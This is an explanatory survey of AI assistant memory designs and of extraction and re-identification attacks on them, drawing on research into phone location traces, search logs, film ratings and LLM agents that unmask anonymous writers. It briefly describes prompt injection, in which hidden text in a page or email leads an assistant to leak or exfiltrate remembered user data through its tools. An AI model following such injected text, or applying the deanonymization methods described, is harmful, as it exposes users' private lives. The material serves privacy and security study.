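# Long-Term AI Assistant Memory as a Target for Extraction and Inference Attacks

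## What an AI assistant remembers and who could obtain it

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a program that answers requests written in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which takes in text and produces a continuation. The model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so early assistants began each conversation with no information from previous ones. Since 2024, their developers have added assistant memory, which is information about a user that an assistant keeps after a conversation ends and uses in later ones. A memory record is a single stored item, such as a saved fact, a summary of a session or a past exchange.

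OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, built its newest memory system for "hundreds of millions of users and multi-year time horizons", according to its June 2026 post *Dreaming*. Several years of conversation can touch on a person's job, health, family, travel and debts. An adversary who copied the records would have all of that. Someone who got only part of them, or a copy with the name removed, might still work out whose they were and learn things the user never wrote down. Researchers have studied this kind of inference for about two decades in phone location data, search logs and film ratings. For assistants, much of the risk depends on the form the memory takes.

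### Four forms of memory

The oldest form of assistant memory is a list of saved facts. ChatGPT got one in April 2024 and added to it mainly when a user gave a strong cue such as "remember". Gemini keeps a similar list, and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives examples that include a user who owns no car and one who teaches English. Meta AI also saves some details without being asked, and can use them across all the accounts a person has linked. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a set of short files, one per topic, that Claude updates during the chat and the user can open and edit. Anthropic keeps health, religion, politics and similar subjects out of these files unless the user opts in.

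A second form is a running summary, a profile of the user that a background process writes from past conversations and makes available to the assistant in new ones. OpenAI calls its process "dreaming". The first version, in April 2025, supplemented the saved list. The 2026 version, which OpenAI labels "Dreaming V3", can work without the list and began to reach users on 4 June, according to the news site Thurrott. It also revises old entries, so a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes, in August, a note that the user went. OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, describes both this "improved memory" and the legacy list, and users can switch between them where the option exists. Claude used to work from a summary that Anthropic's software rebuilt every 24 hours and supplied to each new conversation outside a project. By August 2026, only Enterprise plans still used that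 design.

Assistants can also search past conversations directly. Paying Claude users have this feature, and according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, each search appears in the conversation as a visible step. In September 2025, software developer Simon Willison asked Claude to list its tools and found two for this purpose, one that searches old chats by subject and one that fetches recent ones. ChatGPT also draws on chat history, with no separate limit on how much it can refer to. Google renamed Gemini's "past chats" feature "memory" in March 2026. Gemini also draws on Gmail, Google Photos, search history and YouTube for users who allow it. Microsoft 365 Copilot combines saved facts with inferences from earlier chats, and Microsoft scheduled the general release of its chat-history feature for September and October 2026.

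The fourth form is plain text files on the user's own machine. OpenClaw, an assistant that people run themselves, keeps its memory in a folder of such files. Its *Memory overview* describes one file for lasting facts and decisions, an optional one for preferences and relationships, and a dated note for each day. The assistant loads the first two files at the start of a session and searches older notes when it needs them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, keeps a folder of notes for each project and loads up to 200 lines of the index at the start of every conversation. It deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the memory files until the user or Claude removes them.

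### From a passing remark to a later reply

Suppose a user asks for dinner recipes and mentions in passing that night shifts at the hospital have ruined regular mealtimes. The model picks out the part likely to be useful later and stores a line such as "Works night shifts at a hospital". A system that saves individual facts does this during the chat, while one that writes summaries may add the fact later as part of a longer profile.

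In May the user asks when to book a dentist. Before the model sees the question, or while it works on the answer, the assistant's software selects the stored records most relevant to the request and places them in the model's input. This step is called retrieval. OpenClaw's search can match on meaning as well as on exact words, so a question about appointments could bring up the note on night shifts even though the two share no words. Google needs a selection step because a user's emails and photos alone often exceed what its model can read at once "by orders of magnitude", according to *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026).

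Simpler designs skip the selection and insert everything. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a set of tests for misused memories, write this case as

p = [M ‖ q],

where M is the full set of a user's records, q is the new question, and the bars mean that the software joins the two into one text, p. The model then generates its reply from p. In the example, the reply proposes a late-afternoon appointment, after the user has slept.

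An AI assistant can disclose stored records because the model receives them as part of one continuous text, and every word of its reply depends on all of that text. Developers can train or instruct the model to withhold certain records, but this only makes disclosure less likely, not impossible. Encryption does not protect the records at this point either. *MMAG* (Zeppieri, 2025) describes a language-learning app whose developers encrypt each learner's stored biography, but the software still has to add it to the model's input as readable text.

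Irrelevant records get into replies even when nobody is attacking. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models 200 questions, each with a set of records that included some from an unrelated part of the user's life. A second model graded the intrusion from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as a failure. The median failure rate was 53%. The researchers had searched for cases where models fail, so the rate in everyday use is probably much lower. Google has seen milder versions in its own testing. Venkatachary gives the example of a coffee lover who asks for an Australia itinerary and gets one built around coffee shops.

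The assistant's replies go to the user, but its requests to tools go elsewhere. A tool is an outside program that the assistant can operate, such as a web search, a calendar or an email account. The model writes each request as output, so the request can contain anything from the model's input. OpenAI uses this deliberately, and ChatGPT may add a remembered location or diet to a restaurant search. In the dentist example, it might search for practices near the hospital that open late, and the search provider would then hold part of what the user said in March. Sending data out like this to a party who should not have it is called exfiltration, and in 2026 researchers showed that details from Claude's memory could be exfiltrated through ordinary tools.

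*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) adds forgetting and sharing between agents to the stages at which memory needs protection. Forgetting is hard because the remark about night shifts may by now exist in several places. A ChatGPT user who wants it gone has to delete the saved memory and the original chat, then check the summary, stored files and connected apps. Even then, OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. In Claude's current design, deleting a conversation does not delete the memory entries that came from it. Copilot users can erase its inferences by switching off personalization based on chat history, but Microsoft warns that switching it on again within 30 days restores them.

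### Terms for the attacks

The definitions below use the same invented user. Precision and recall are the standard measures of how well an attack works.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction attack | An attack that obtains the stored records themselves | An outsider gets the line "Works night shifts at a hospital" |
| Inference attack | An attack that works out facts the records do not state | From questions about sleep, uniforms and ward rotas, an outsider concludes that the user is a nurse |
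| Re-identification | Finding out which person a record without a name belongs to | An outsider matches a nameless set of records to one particular nurse |
| Auxiliary information | What an adversary already knows about a person from other sources | A public staff page that lists the nurses on each ward |
| Precision | The share of an attacker's guesses that are right | An attacker names the owners of 20 nameless stores and gets 15 right: 75% |
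| Recall | The share of all targets that an attacker correctly identifies | The same attacker had 100 stores to identify and got 15: 15% |
| Prompt injection | Instructions hidden in content an assistant reads, which it then follows as if its user had given them | A recipe page contains hidden text asking for details about the reader, and the assistant supplies them |

The last two percentages describe the same attack, which is why a single figure can mislead. An attacker who guesses only when sure will have high precision and low recall, but can still seriously harm the few people identified, since blackmail requires only one correct name. Profiling a whole population requires high recall.

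Errors in the store also limit what an attacker can learn, because anyone who steals a record gets its mistakes too. Venkatachary mentions a case in which the model assumes a user is a heavy metal fan because of a receipt for concert tickets, when the tickets were a present for a brother.

### Who could obtain the records

Another user of the same assistant should not be able to obtain a person's records, since consumer products give each account its own store. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the risk of exposure is highest when users share a common store. A customer-service assistant might keep records this way. A household that shares one login has the same problem on a smaller scale.

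Someone who writes a web page or an email has no access to the memory store, but can put instructions in text that the assistant will later read. This attack, called prompt injection, can make the assistant use its own access to disclose the user's data. What the attacker can obtain depends on which records are in the model's input in a given session, which others the assistant can look up, and which tools it can send data through. An assistant that can read a mailbox and open web addresses exposes much more to this attacker than one that can only chat.

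A tool provider sees whatever the assistant includes in its requests to the tool. VentureBeat reported that when a user connects an outside app, ChatGPT lists the types of data it may share with the app's developer. The list doesn't show the data itself, so the user may not know which remembered detail went into a particular request. For some questions Meta AI cannot answer, Meta shares the user's messages and general information, such as the user's region, with selected partners.

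A thief can obtain an assistant's memories through the user's account or device. Whoever controls the account can read the memory page, search old chats and export data. Companies have made exporting easier because they want customers to be able to switch. In *Make the switch*, Sanglaji (2026) announced that Gemini would accept a summary of the user written by a rival assistant, or a whole chat history in a single compressed file. A thief with the owner's login could take either just as easily as the owner. On the device, an assistant like OpenClaw keeps its memories in plain files. Malicious software that copies a user's documents can copy these too, without manipulating a model.

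The company that runs the assistant holds the most data. Its systems have to process the records in readable form, and staff with the right permissions may be able to see them. Even when activity saving is off, for example, Google keeps Gemini conversations for up to 72 hours. The company can also use records to train later models. Google does not train directly on a user's Gmail inbox or photo library, but it trains on prompts and replies, and on the "summaries, excerpts and inferences" used to produce those replies.

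Employers also have access to what an assistant remembers at work. Owners of a Claude Team or Enterprise account cannot open an employee's memories in the product, but Anthropic includes memory entries in the data exports that administrators can make. The exports also contain incognito chats, which employees no longer see in their own history. Microsoft similarly warns that an IT administrator may be able to read Copilot's temporary chats for as long as the organization retains them.

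A court can order a company to produce the records it holds, and a buyer of the company may acquire them, subject to the law and the privacy terms. Neither has to defeat any security measure. Their access depends mostly on what the company has kept. For example, Anthropic keeps a business customer's incognito chats with Claude for at least 30 days.

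## Phone location records: a few places and times single out most people

A thief who copies an assistant's memory records without the account name still has to work out whose they are. Researchers have studied this problem closely in phone location data, where each record is little more than a place and a time. A mobile network logs the antenna a phone connects to when its owner makes a call or sends a text, and after a few months the log shows much of that person's routine. Operators who share these logs with researchers usually replace the phone number with a random code. The code hides the owner only if other people were in the same places at the same times.

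### Unicity and the 2013 study

In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues analysed fifteen months of phone records for 1.5 million people in a small European country. Each person's trace was a list of points, each recording the nearest antenna and the hour. The researchers drew random points from each of a sample of traces and checked whether any other trace contained the same points. Four points singled out 95% of people. Two points singled out about half, according to *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing* (2019), a survey of attacks on location data. The hardest trace to single out took eleven points.

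To learn four points about someone, an outsider would only have to place the person within a couple of hundred yards of an antenna, at some time in a given hour, on four occasions in a year, according to the MIT News article *How hard is it to 'de-anonymize' cellphone data?* A few Twitter posts could provide enough information to do this.

Researchers call the share of people whom a given number of points single out the unicity of a dataset. For p points and N people,

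ε_p = (1/N) Σ_u Pr[K(P_u) = 1],

where P_u is a set of p points drawn at random from person u's trace, and K counts the traces in the dataset that contain all of them. A count of 1 means that only u's own trace fits. An invented dataset of six people shows how the calculation works.

| Trace | Monday 9:00 | Monday 13:00 | Monday 20:00 | Pairs of points that fit only this trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
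| 1 | Station | Hospital | Park | 0 of 3 |
| 2 | Station | Hospital | Gym | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | Station | Market | Park | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | Harbour | Hospital | Park | 2 of 3 |
| 5 | Harbour | Market | Gym | 2 of 3 |
| 6 | Station | Market | Gym | 0 of 3 |

With one point, unicity is zero, because at least two traces share each point. With two points, 6 of the 18 possible pairs fit only one trace, so unicity is 33%. For example, only trace 2 has the hospital at 13:00 and the gym at 20:00. With all three points, unicity is 100%, because no two traces are the same.

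Unicity can rise even faster in real data. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) gives figures for 100,000 people in Japan, whose records are accurate to 500 metres and half an hour. One point singled out about 13% of them and two points singled out about 97%, because many people share any one point but few of them also share a second.

Making the records vaguer helps less than one might expect. De Montjoye and colleagues merged neighbouring antennas and widened the time windows, and found that unicity falls approximately as the 1/10 power of the resolution:

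ε ∝ r^(−1/10),

where r is how many times coarser the data have become. Suppose an operator reports times to the nearest 15 hours instead of the nearest hour. Then r is 15, the tenth root of 15 is about 1.31, and a unicity of 95% falls to 95/1.31, or about 72%. This simple version of the rule is too gentle, because MIT News reported that 15-hour windows, or groups of 15 adjacent antennas, left half of the people unique. Still, those are records too vague to tell morning from evening.

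### Whether a larger crowd hides people

The privacy researcher Khaled El Emam objected in 2015 that someone can be unique among a million people but have plenty of matches among 20 million. His article, written for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, criticised *Unique in the shopping mall*, a study of payment cards rather than phones. The study, by de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, had found that four purchases singled out 90% of 1.1 million people.

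El Emam reasoned that the 1.1 million people were probably a 5% sample of some 22 million adults. To study uniqueness in the whole population, El Emam simulated one in which each person either had a unique set of purchases or shared the same set with exactly one other person. A 5% sample that includes one member of such a pair usually leaves out the other, so the included person looks unique. Even if all 22 million people were in pairs, about 95% of the sample would look unique. A sample in which 90% of people look unique could therefore come from a population in which fewer than 1% are, and El Emam thought this was the more likely conclusion.

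El Emam was right that risk depends on everyone who could be the match. But the 1% figure assumes that people who are not unique come in exact pairs, which makes a sample nearly as misleading as it can be.

Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) replied in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*. De Montjoye had led both earlier studies. The new one used three months of phone records for one million people, again by hour and antenna. The researchers measured unicity in random subsets of different sizes to see how it fell as the population grew. With three points, it fell from 98% among 100,000 people to 93% among a million.

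They also tried El Emam's method on their own data. Two points singled out 86% of people in a subset of 200,000. From this, the method predicted that two points would single out 30% of the full million, but the measured figure was about 70%. Farzanehfar and colleagues then proved that the method always returns the lowest unicity the larger dataset could have.

The researchers had no real traces for populations beyond a million, so they wrote a model that generates artificial ones. It assigns each invented person ten connected antennas and a number of records. For each record, it then picks a time and one of the ten antennas, following the daily rhythms and the preference for a few places found in the real data. Separately, they calculated a lower bound on unicity that holds under certain assumptions.

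| People in the dataset | Points | Unicity | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4 | 98% | Measured |
| 20 million | 4 | at least 73% | Lower bound |
| 60 million | 4 | 93% | Model |
| 60 million | 4 | at least 22% | Lower bound |
| 60 million | 5 | at least 87% | Lower bound |

The bound holds independently of the model because it rests on a proof that unicity falls along a convex curve, so each extra million people lowers it by less than the million before. A straight line that continues the slope at the end of the measured data, between 900,000 and one million people, must therefore run below the true curve. For four points, the line falls to 22% at 60 million people. For five points, the slope is much flatter, so the bound is far higher.

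The proof assumes that all traces come from the same distribution and are independent of one another. Couples who travel together violate the independence assumption, although Farzanehfar and colleagues treat links between particular people as negligible in a large dataset. The slope is also an estimate, and extrapolating over another 59 million people magnifies any small error in it.

The 93% estimate also depends on the model's assumptions that its inputs are independent of one another and that patterns found among one million people hold for 60 million. The researchers tested the model by running 63 versions with different inputs for a population of 20 million. Four-point unicity averaged 88%, and the lowest result was 43%. With the original inputs, the model may slightly overestimate unicity, because it gives around 99% for 20 million people, above the 98% measured for one million, and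 unicity can only fall as people are added to the dataset.

So 93% is a reasonable estimate with a wide margin, and 1% looks far too low for phone records. Even 22% is well above the 5% re-identification risk that the UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts. The 2021 study predicts that unicity will fall slowly for card payments too, but did not test them.

Geography and habits also affect how many people can be singled out. In *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2015) applied the four-point test to 34 days of call records from 4.57 million people in Shenzhen, China. The test singled out nearly 75% of them, clearly fewer than in the European data, though the records also covered a much shorter period.

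### From a unique trace to a name

Even a unique trace contains only a code and a list of places. To link it to a name, an adversary needs auxiliary information that contains both the name and some of the same movements. *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing* lists several ways to get this information, such as following the person, collecting location-tagged social media posts, or obtaining part of the original data through a security breach.

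Unicity tests make this step look easier than it is, because they draw the adversary's points from the dataset under attack, so an exact match always exists. Kondor, Hashemian and colleagues (2017), in *Towards matching user mobility traces in large-scale datasets*, call this a fundamental difference from matching two separate datasets. With separate datasets, a post sent at 12:58 may have no phone record until 13:04, after its author has moved. The author might also use another phone network, and then the best match in the data is someone else.

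Kondor and colleagues estimated how many people they could match between phone records from 2.8 million people in Singapore and travel card records from 3.3 million. They estimated about 8% with one week of data and about 33% with one month. For very active, regular users, the one-month estimate was 60%. They had no list of true matches to check these estimates against.

The results varied widely where researchers could check them. *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing* describes a method by Riederer and colleagues that reached 95% precision and 70% recall at best, on fairly small datasets. Wang and colleagues later tested this method and several others on large real datasets and found precision well below 20%, even when the adversary had tens of points. Their own improved method found the right person at most 40% of the time. Even so, an adversary who can match a fifth of a large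 population can identify many people.

An adversary who does not know when someone was where can use addresses instead. A person's two most-visited places are usually home and work, and neither is hard to find out. The nurse in the earlier example might appear on a hospital's public staff page and in a property register. These pairs are less distinctive than four exact points:

- *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices*, another survey, describes an analysis of US census data in which the combination of home and work area uniquely identified 5% of people.
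- Zang and Bolot studied the two antennas that each customer of a US phone network used most. With home and work addresses to compare them with, an adversary could identify up to 35% of customers, according to *Mobile Network Data for Public Health*.
- In Shenzhen, Yin and colleagues found that the top two places singled out 17% of people who averaged at least one call a day. Adding the third, which might be a child's school or a shopping centre, raised this to 49%. The top place alone singled out almost nobody.

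The figures differ partly because the studies divide the map into areas of different sizes. Home and work locations are useful to an adversary because they change slowly, so an address found today may match last year's records. A dated post helps only if the records cover that date.

A phone network knows its subscribers' names from billing, so it could use its location records to identify who wrote a pseudonymous post. In *There goes Wally*, Pyrgelis, Kourtellis and colleagues (2018) asked how many location tags a network would need to link a pseudonym to a subscriber. They used one day of records from a network with more than 30 million users in one country. The records were far more detailed than call records, with an average of 279 events per person.

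| Location tags from one day | Traces matched, times to 5 minutes | Traces matched, times to 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | – |
| 3 | 80% | – |
| 4 | 95% | 35% |
| 10 | almost all | 81% |

All these figures are for places accurate to 200 metres. One tag almost never produced a unique match. The hourly column shows how much the 95% figure depends on precise times, at least when all the points come from a single day. People who visited more places were much easier to match. Those whom three tags always singled out had visited 17 places on average, compared with about 5 for those whom three tags almost never singled out. Tags from quiet locations or working hours were also more identifying.

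Pyrgelis and colleagues did not identify anyone. The operator had removed the names from the data, and the researchers simulated the tags by drawing points from the traces, partly because identifying real authors would have required consent. Their experiment is therefore closer to a unicity test than to a trial of the full attack.

Researchers have identified people in real records, though. After a freedom of information request, New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission released the times, places, fares and tips of every yellow cab ride in 2013, without passengers' names. According to *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing*, a researcher named Tockar searched gossip blogs for when and where celebrities had taken cabs, then found matching rides that showed where some of them had come from or gone to and how much they had tipped. Pintér (2024) explains in *Revealing urban area from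 mobile positioning data* that photographs helped because they often showed the cab's number, which the city had disguised badly in the data.

The taxi records came from a public body, but companies also release location data. Yahoo Japan supplied the 100,000 Japanese traces, which cover 90 days in a city that the publishers did not name. Pintér identified the city as Nagoya by comparing a map of phone activity with the coastline, since few phones are active over water. This made it possible to connect people's homes and routes to real streets, which an adversary would need to do to use most kinds of auxiliary information, but it did not name any of the people.

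### What places reveal about a named person

Once an adversary knows whose trace it is, they also learn the other places and times in it. Home is often the easiest place to find. Pintér assumed that people lived where their phones were most active between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m. The number of homes this method assigned to each town had a correlation of 0.89 with the Japanese census, but Pintér had no real addresses to check individual guesses against.

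A home address gives a rough idea of income, because researchers can look up property prices in the area. The estimate is more reliable for a neighbourhood than for one person, who may rent a room in an expensive street. Farzanehfar and colleagues also cite a 2015 study by Blumenstock and colleagues that predicted wealth and poverty from phone metadata. That metadata includes calling habits as well as places, so the study did not test location alone.

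Inferences about religion and health rest mostly on what the visited buildings are for. *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing* lists regular visits to a place of worship as a sign of religion, party meetings as a sign of political views, and frequent visits to healthcare facilities as a sign of illness. These are sensible guesses, but the survey gives no error rates for them. Anyone who counted visits and ignored the hours would mistake a nurse who works nights at a hospital for a very sick patient. Someone could still lose a job or an insurance policy because of such a mistake.

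Repeated encounters between two phones can reveal a friendship. Pyrgelis and colleagues describe work by Srivatsa and Hicks, who identified people by comparing encounters in location traces with friendships on a social network. Each of their three datasets had fewer than 100 users, so it is unclear how well this works in a city. Farzanehfar and colleagues cite larger studies on friendship, but these mapped who phones whom rather than who is in the same place. They also list sleeping hours, age, gender and personality among the things researchers have predicted from location data.

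An adversary can sometimes learn such facts without finding a unique match. *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing* gives an invented example in which the known points fit two traces, both from people who earn €74,000 a year, so the adversary learns the income without knowing which trace is the right one. Similarly, in El Emam's simulation, everyone who was not unique had a double with exactly the same purchases, so an adversary who had narrowed the search to those two would know every shop the person had visited.

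## Search logs, film ratings and chat transcripts: putting names to anonymous text

Unlike location traces, an assistant's memory records are mostly ordinary sentences, which can identify their author even when they contain no name. Two American companies accidentally showed this in 2006 when they published customer data with numbers in place of names.

AOL, an internet provider with its own search engine, posted three months of its users' searches for researchers to use. The release contained 21,011,340 queries from 657,426 accounts, according to the World Privacy Forum's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2006). Each account had the same ID number throughout, so anyone could read all of one user's searches in order, with the time of each.

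Barbaro and Zeller (2006), in *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, identified one of these users with little work. No. 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for homes sold in a particular subdivision, and for several people with the surname Arnold. Together, the searches singled out one person, as points in a location trace can, and the two reporters used them to find Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that they were hers.

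A stranger who had Arnold's name and her searches could also easily have drawn the wrong conclusions about her health. The log included searches for "hand tremors" and "bipolar", which she said she had looked up for friends. AOL took the data down after about a week, but other people had already copied it.

### Matching film ratings

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, released about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. Each record listed the films a subscriber had rated, with a score from 1 to 5 and a date for each. Netflix argued that subscribers probably could not reliably find even their own records, because it had published only a small sample.

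Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, wrote a program that could. It takes a few films that an adversary knows a person has seen and compares them with every record in the data. A record gains points for each of these films that it contains with a similar rating and date. Rare films earn more points than popular ones, with a weight of

w = 1 / log(n),

where n is the number of subscribers who rated the film. A film with 100 ratings therefore counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000. The program accepts the record with the highest score only if it is well ahead of the second best. Otherwise it reports that it has found no match.

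The adversary needs to know surprisingly little:

- Eight ratings singled out 99% of records, even if two of them were wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days.
- Two ratings singled out 68%, with dates accurate to three days.
- Without any dates, six correct ratings out of eight singled out 84%, as long as the films were outside the 500 most popular.

In these experiments, as in the tests of unicity in phone records, the adversary's knowledge came from the dataset itself. Narayanan and Shmatikov also tried matching a few dozen real users of IMDb, where people review films publicly. They found two strong matches, with the top record 28 standard deviations ahead of the second for one user and 15 for the other. For nearly all the other users, the gap was no more than 2 standard deviations.

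The researchers could not confirm either match, because Netflix had released no names. Netflix had also published records for only about an eighth of its subscribers, so the right person might have been missing from the data. To test this case, the researchers deleted the target's record and ran the search again. With enough known ratings, the program usually returned no match, which was correct. The two IMDb matches are therefore convincing, but a sample of a few dozen IMDb users does not show how many people an adversary could identify.

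This method depends on structured data. IMDb and Netflix both record a film, a rating and a date, so a program can compare them column by column. Ordinary writing lacks this structure. Suppose the nurse in the earlier examples writes "on nights again this week" on one website and "home from the ward, sun's coming up" on another. Both suggest someone who works nights, but they have no words in common. Before language models, an adversary needed a person to read them and notice the connection.

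### Agents that read the text

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used language models to put names to anonymous text. Their first test used an agent, a model that can run web searches and decide what to look for next. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and usernames, and asked the agent to identify the user.

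The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly, or 67%. It named 25 wrongly and gave no answer for nearly all the others, so its precision was 90%. Each profile cost between $1 and $4. The researchers think the same work could take a human investigator hours.

A separate test used no web search and ran in the opposite direction, starting with 987 LinkedIn profiles and trying to match each to one of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The system summarised the text from both sites, shortlisted similar accounts for each profile, compared those more carefully and rated its confidence in the best match. For comparison, the researchers adapted the Netflix method by reducing each person to 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as cities, employers and programming languages.

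| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similarity search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Similarity search, then comparison by a language model | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the full system correctly identified about 445 of the 987 people and made four or five mistakes, while the Netflix method identified one person. As with phone records, a larger pool of candidates offered only limited protection. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68% with 1,000 candidate accounts to 55% with 89,000.

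People who had written more about the same subjects were much easier to match. Lermen and colleagues split the posts of each of 9,781 Reddit users into two profiles, according to the film forums the posts appeared in. At 90% precision, the system matched 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both profiles, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. In another experiment, they split each user's comments by date, with a year's gap between the halves, and the system still matched a third of users at 99% precision.

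### Where the tests were easier than real life

People who link to their LinkedIn profile may reveal more in their posts than people who are trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their edited profiles are "much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts". They expect recall to be lower in practice, but see no reason why a careful attacker would make more wrong guesses.

Even if that is right, precision can fall, because it also depends on what share of the targets are among the candidates. In the LinkedIn test, every target had an account among them. Suppose an attack finds half of the people who have an account and makes a wrong guess for 1% of all targets. If all 10,000 targets have accounts, it produces 5,000 right answers and 100 wrong ones, a precision of 98%. If only 100 of them have accounts, it produces 50 right answers and about 100 wrong ones, and precision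 drops to 33%.

The researchers examined this problem by adding 5,000 Reddit profiles that had no match. They calculated that an attacker could find about 9% of matchable users at 90% precision even if only one target in 10,000 had a match. The test was too small to support this estimate. That precision requires a wrong guess for no more than about one unmatched profile in a million, a rate too low to measure with 5,000 profiles. If the true rate of wrong guesses were one in 5,000, precision would be about 4%. The attack is therefore much more worrying when an adversary has good reason to expect the target's other account to be in the data.

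Lermen and colleagues think that language models have mainly made re-identification less work, since the models use clues that a skilled investigator would also notice. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. From the AOL data, they selected 40 search histories that were rich in clues but did not include searches for the user's own name. A web-searching agent proposed a specific person for 10 of them, and the researchers found public evidence to support each proposal. Reporters could have done the same in 2006, but it would have taken them much longer.

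There is also evidence that the ability to identify people from anonymous data has improved. Ko and colleagues repeated the Netflix experiment with 1,000 subscribers and deliberately inaccurate ratings and dates. Given only two ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right record 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the original method and 53% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, both models and the original method scored between 97% and 99%, so GPT-5's advantage was confined to cases with little information.

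Language models can be more accurate than people at identifying authors, as well as cheaper. Academic journals often hide authors' names from reviewers. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports that human researchers correctly guessed the author of an anonymised manuscript 11% of the time, while language models did so 42% of the time under the same conditions.

### Interviews conducted by an AI

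People write forum posts for an audience but usually talk to an assistant in private. Several researchers have therefore studied 1,250 interviews in which an AI system called Anthropic Interviewer asked professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI in their work. Anthropic removed some identifying details before it released the transcripts on 4 December 2025.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) tried to identify the scientists. A model first picked out the 24 transcripts that mentioned published work, and an agent then searched for publications that fitted the descriptions. The agent found convincing matches for six of the 24. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

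A matching publication does not always identify one person. Some of the six transcripts led to a thesis, which has a single author, but a paper with several authors only narrows the search to those names. Li also noticed that participants often revealed more details in answer to the interviewer's follow-up questions, and that together these details made a project easy to recognise.

Li reported the problem to Anthropic within a day of the release. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and it described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the script for the general workforce interviews had assured people that their answers "won't be personally attributed to you". Participants may reasonably have taken this to mean that nobody could identify them. Some of the scientists had doubted their own technical skills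 or implicitly criticized colleagues.

Lermen and colleagues later searched for 33 of the scientists who had discussed their past research. Their agent proposed names for 11 and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers judged nine names correct and rejected the other two because details in the transcripts contradicted them.

Neither the six nor the nine is fully verified, because the dataset does not include the participants' names. The researchers had to judge each match by comparing the transcript with public information about the candidate, the same kind of evidence the agent used to find the candidate. A close collaborator on the same project might fit that evidence almost as well. No one knows how many scientists the agents missed. Ko and colleagues also found six matches in this dataset, but could not tell whether they were the same six as Li's, because neither team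 disclosed any identities.

In October 2026, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. The first searches gave 124 confident answers, but 60 of these pointed to Anthropic's dataset instead of a person. Wen and Li then repeated the searches and kept a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs, which left 43 people, or 3.4% of the participants. Repetition helps remove lucky guesses, but a model can make the same mistake every time.

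Wen and Li therefore created 822 artificial interviews with subjects whose identities they knew. They took public information about real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum, and had a model write an interview about each person without naming them. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones. The best models identified 47% to 48% of the people. When the six strongest set-ups expressed high confidence, they were right 89% to 97% of the time, so an attacker could discard most wrong answers without checking them.

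Without web access, three models still named 15% to 28% of the people using only what they had learned in training. Removing the names of people, places and organisations from the text also had a limited effect. In a sample of 143 interviews where at least one model had identified the interviewee, at least one still did so in 85% of cases after the names were removed. A job description combined with a project and a date can identify someone without containing any name.

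These results probably overstate the risk to most people, because the 822 people had public careers and many were journalists, filmmakers or company founders. Among confident answers, average recall was 51% for professors but 6% for actors. Professors' jobs and publications are easy to look up, while an actor shares each film credit with a large cast. The 3.4% from the real interviews may be closer to the risk for ordinary professionals, but most of that search used a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, and a stronger one would probably find more people.

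### Ordinary chats

An interview about someone's work contains details about their career. Everyday conversations with an assistant cover more subjects, and fewer of these leave a public record. Ko and colleagues tested 30 ChatGPT conversations from their own research group, after masking names, email addresses and file paths. The agent named one person, who was a member of the group, by combining clues about their employer, research topic, publications and career dates. For most of the other conversations, it only narrowed the search to a broad group of people.

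One successful case is not enough to estimate how often this would work, but the researchers give a good reason why a chat may reveal more than a search log. A search for "knee pain" discloses very little, whereas an assistant might ask how the injury happened, and the user might reply with the date, the place and the sport.

An adversary who already has some of a person's chats can look for others by the same author without searching the web. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who switches to a service that passes messages on without a name, after an AI company has stored their old conversations under a known account. The researchers tested whether the company could link the new conversations to the old account by comparing their content and style. A thief with a nameless set of records and some named chats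 could make the same comparison.

The attack worked much better on coding sessions than on general chats. In SWE-Chat, a collection of programmers' sessions with AI coding tools, it correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of about 30 returning users. In WildChat, a much larger collection of general chats, it did so for at most about 10% of returning users. The programmers had more conversations to compare, an average of 27 each against 7 in WildChat.

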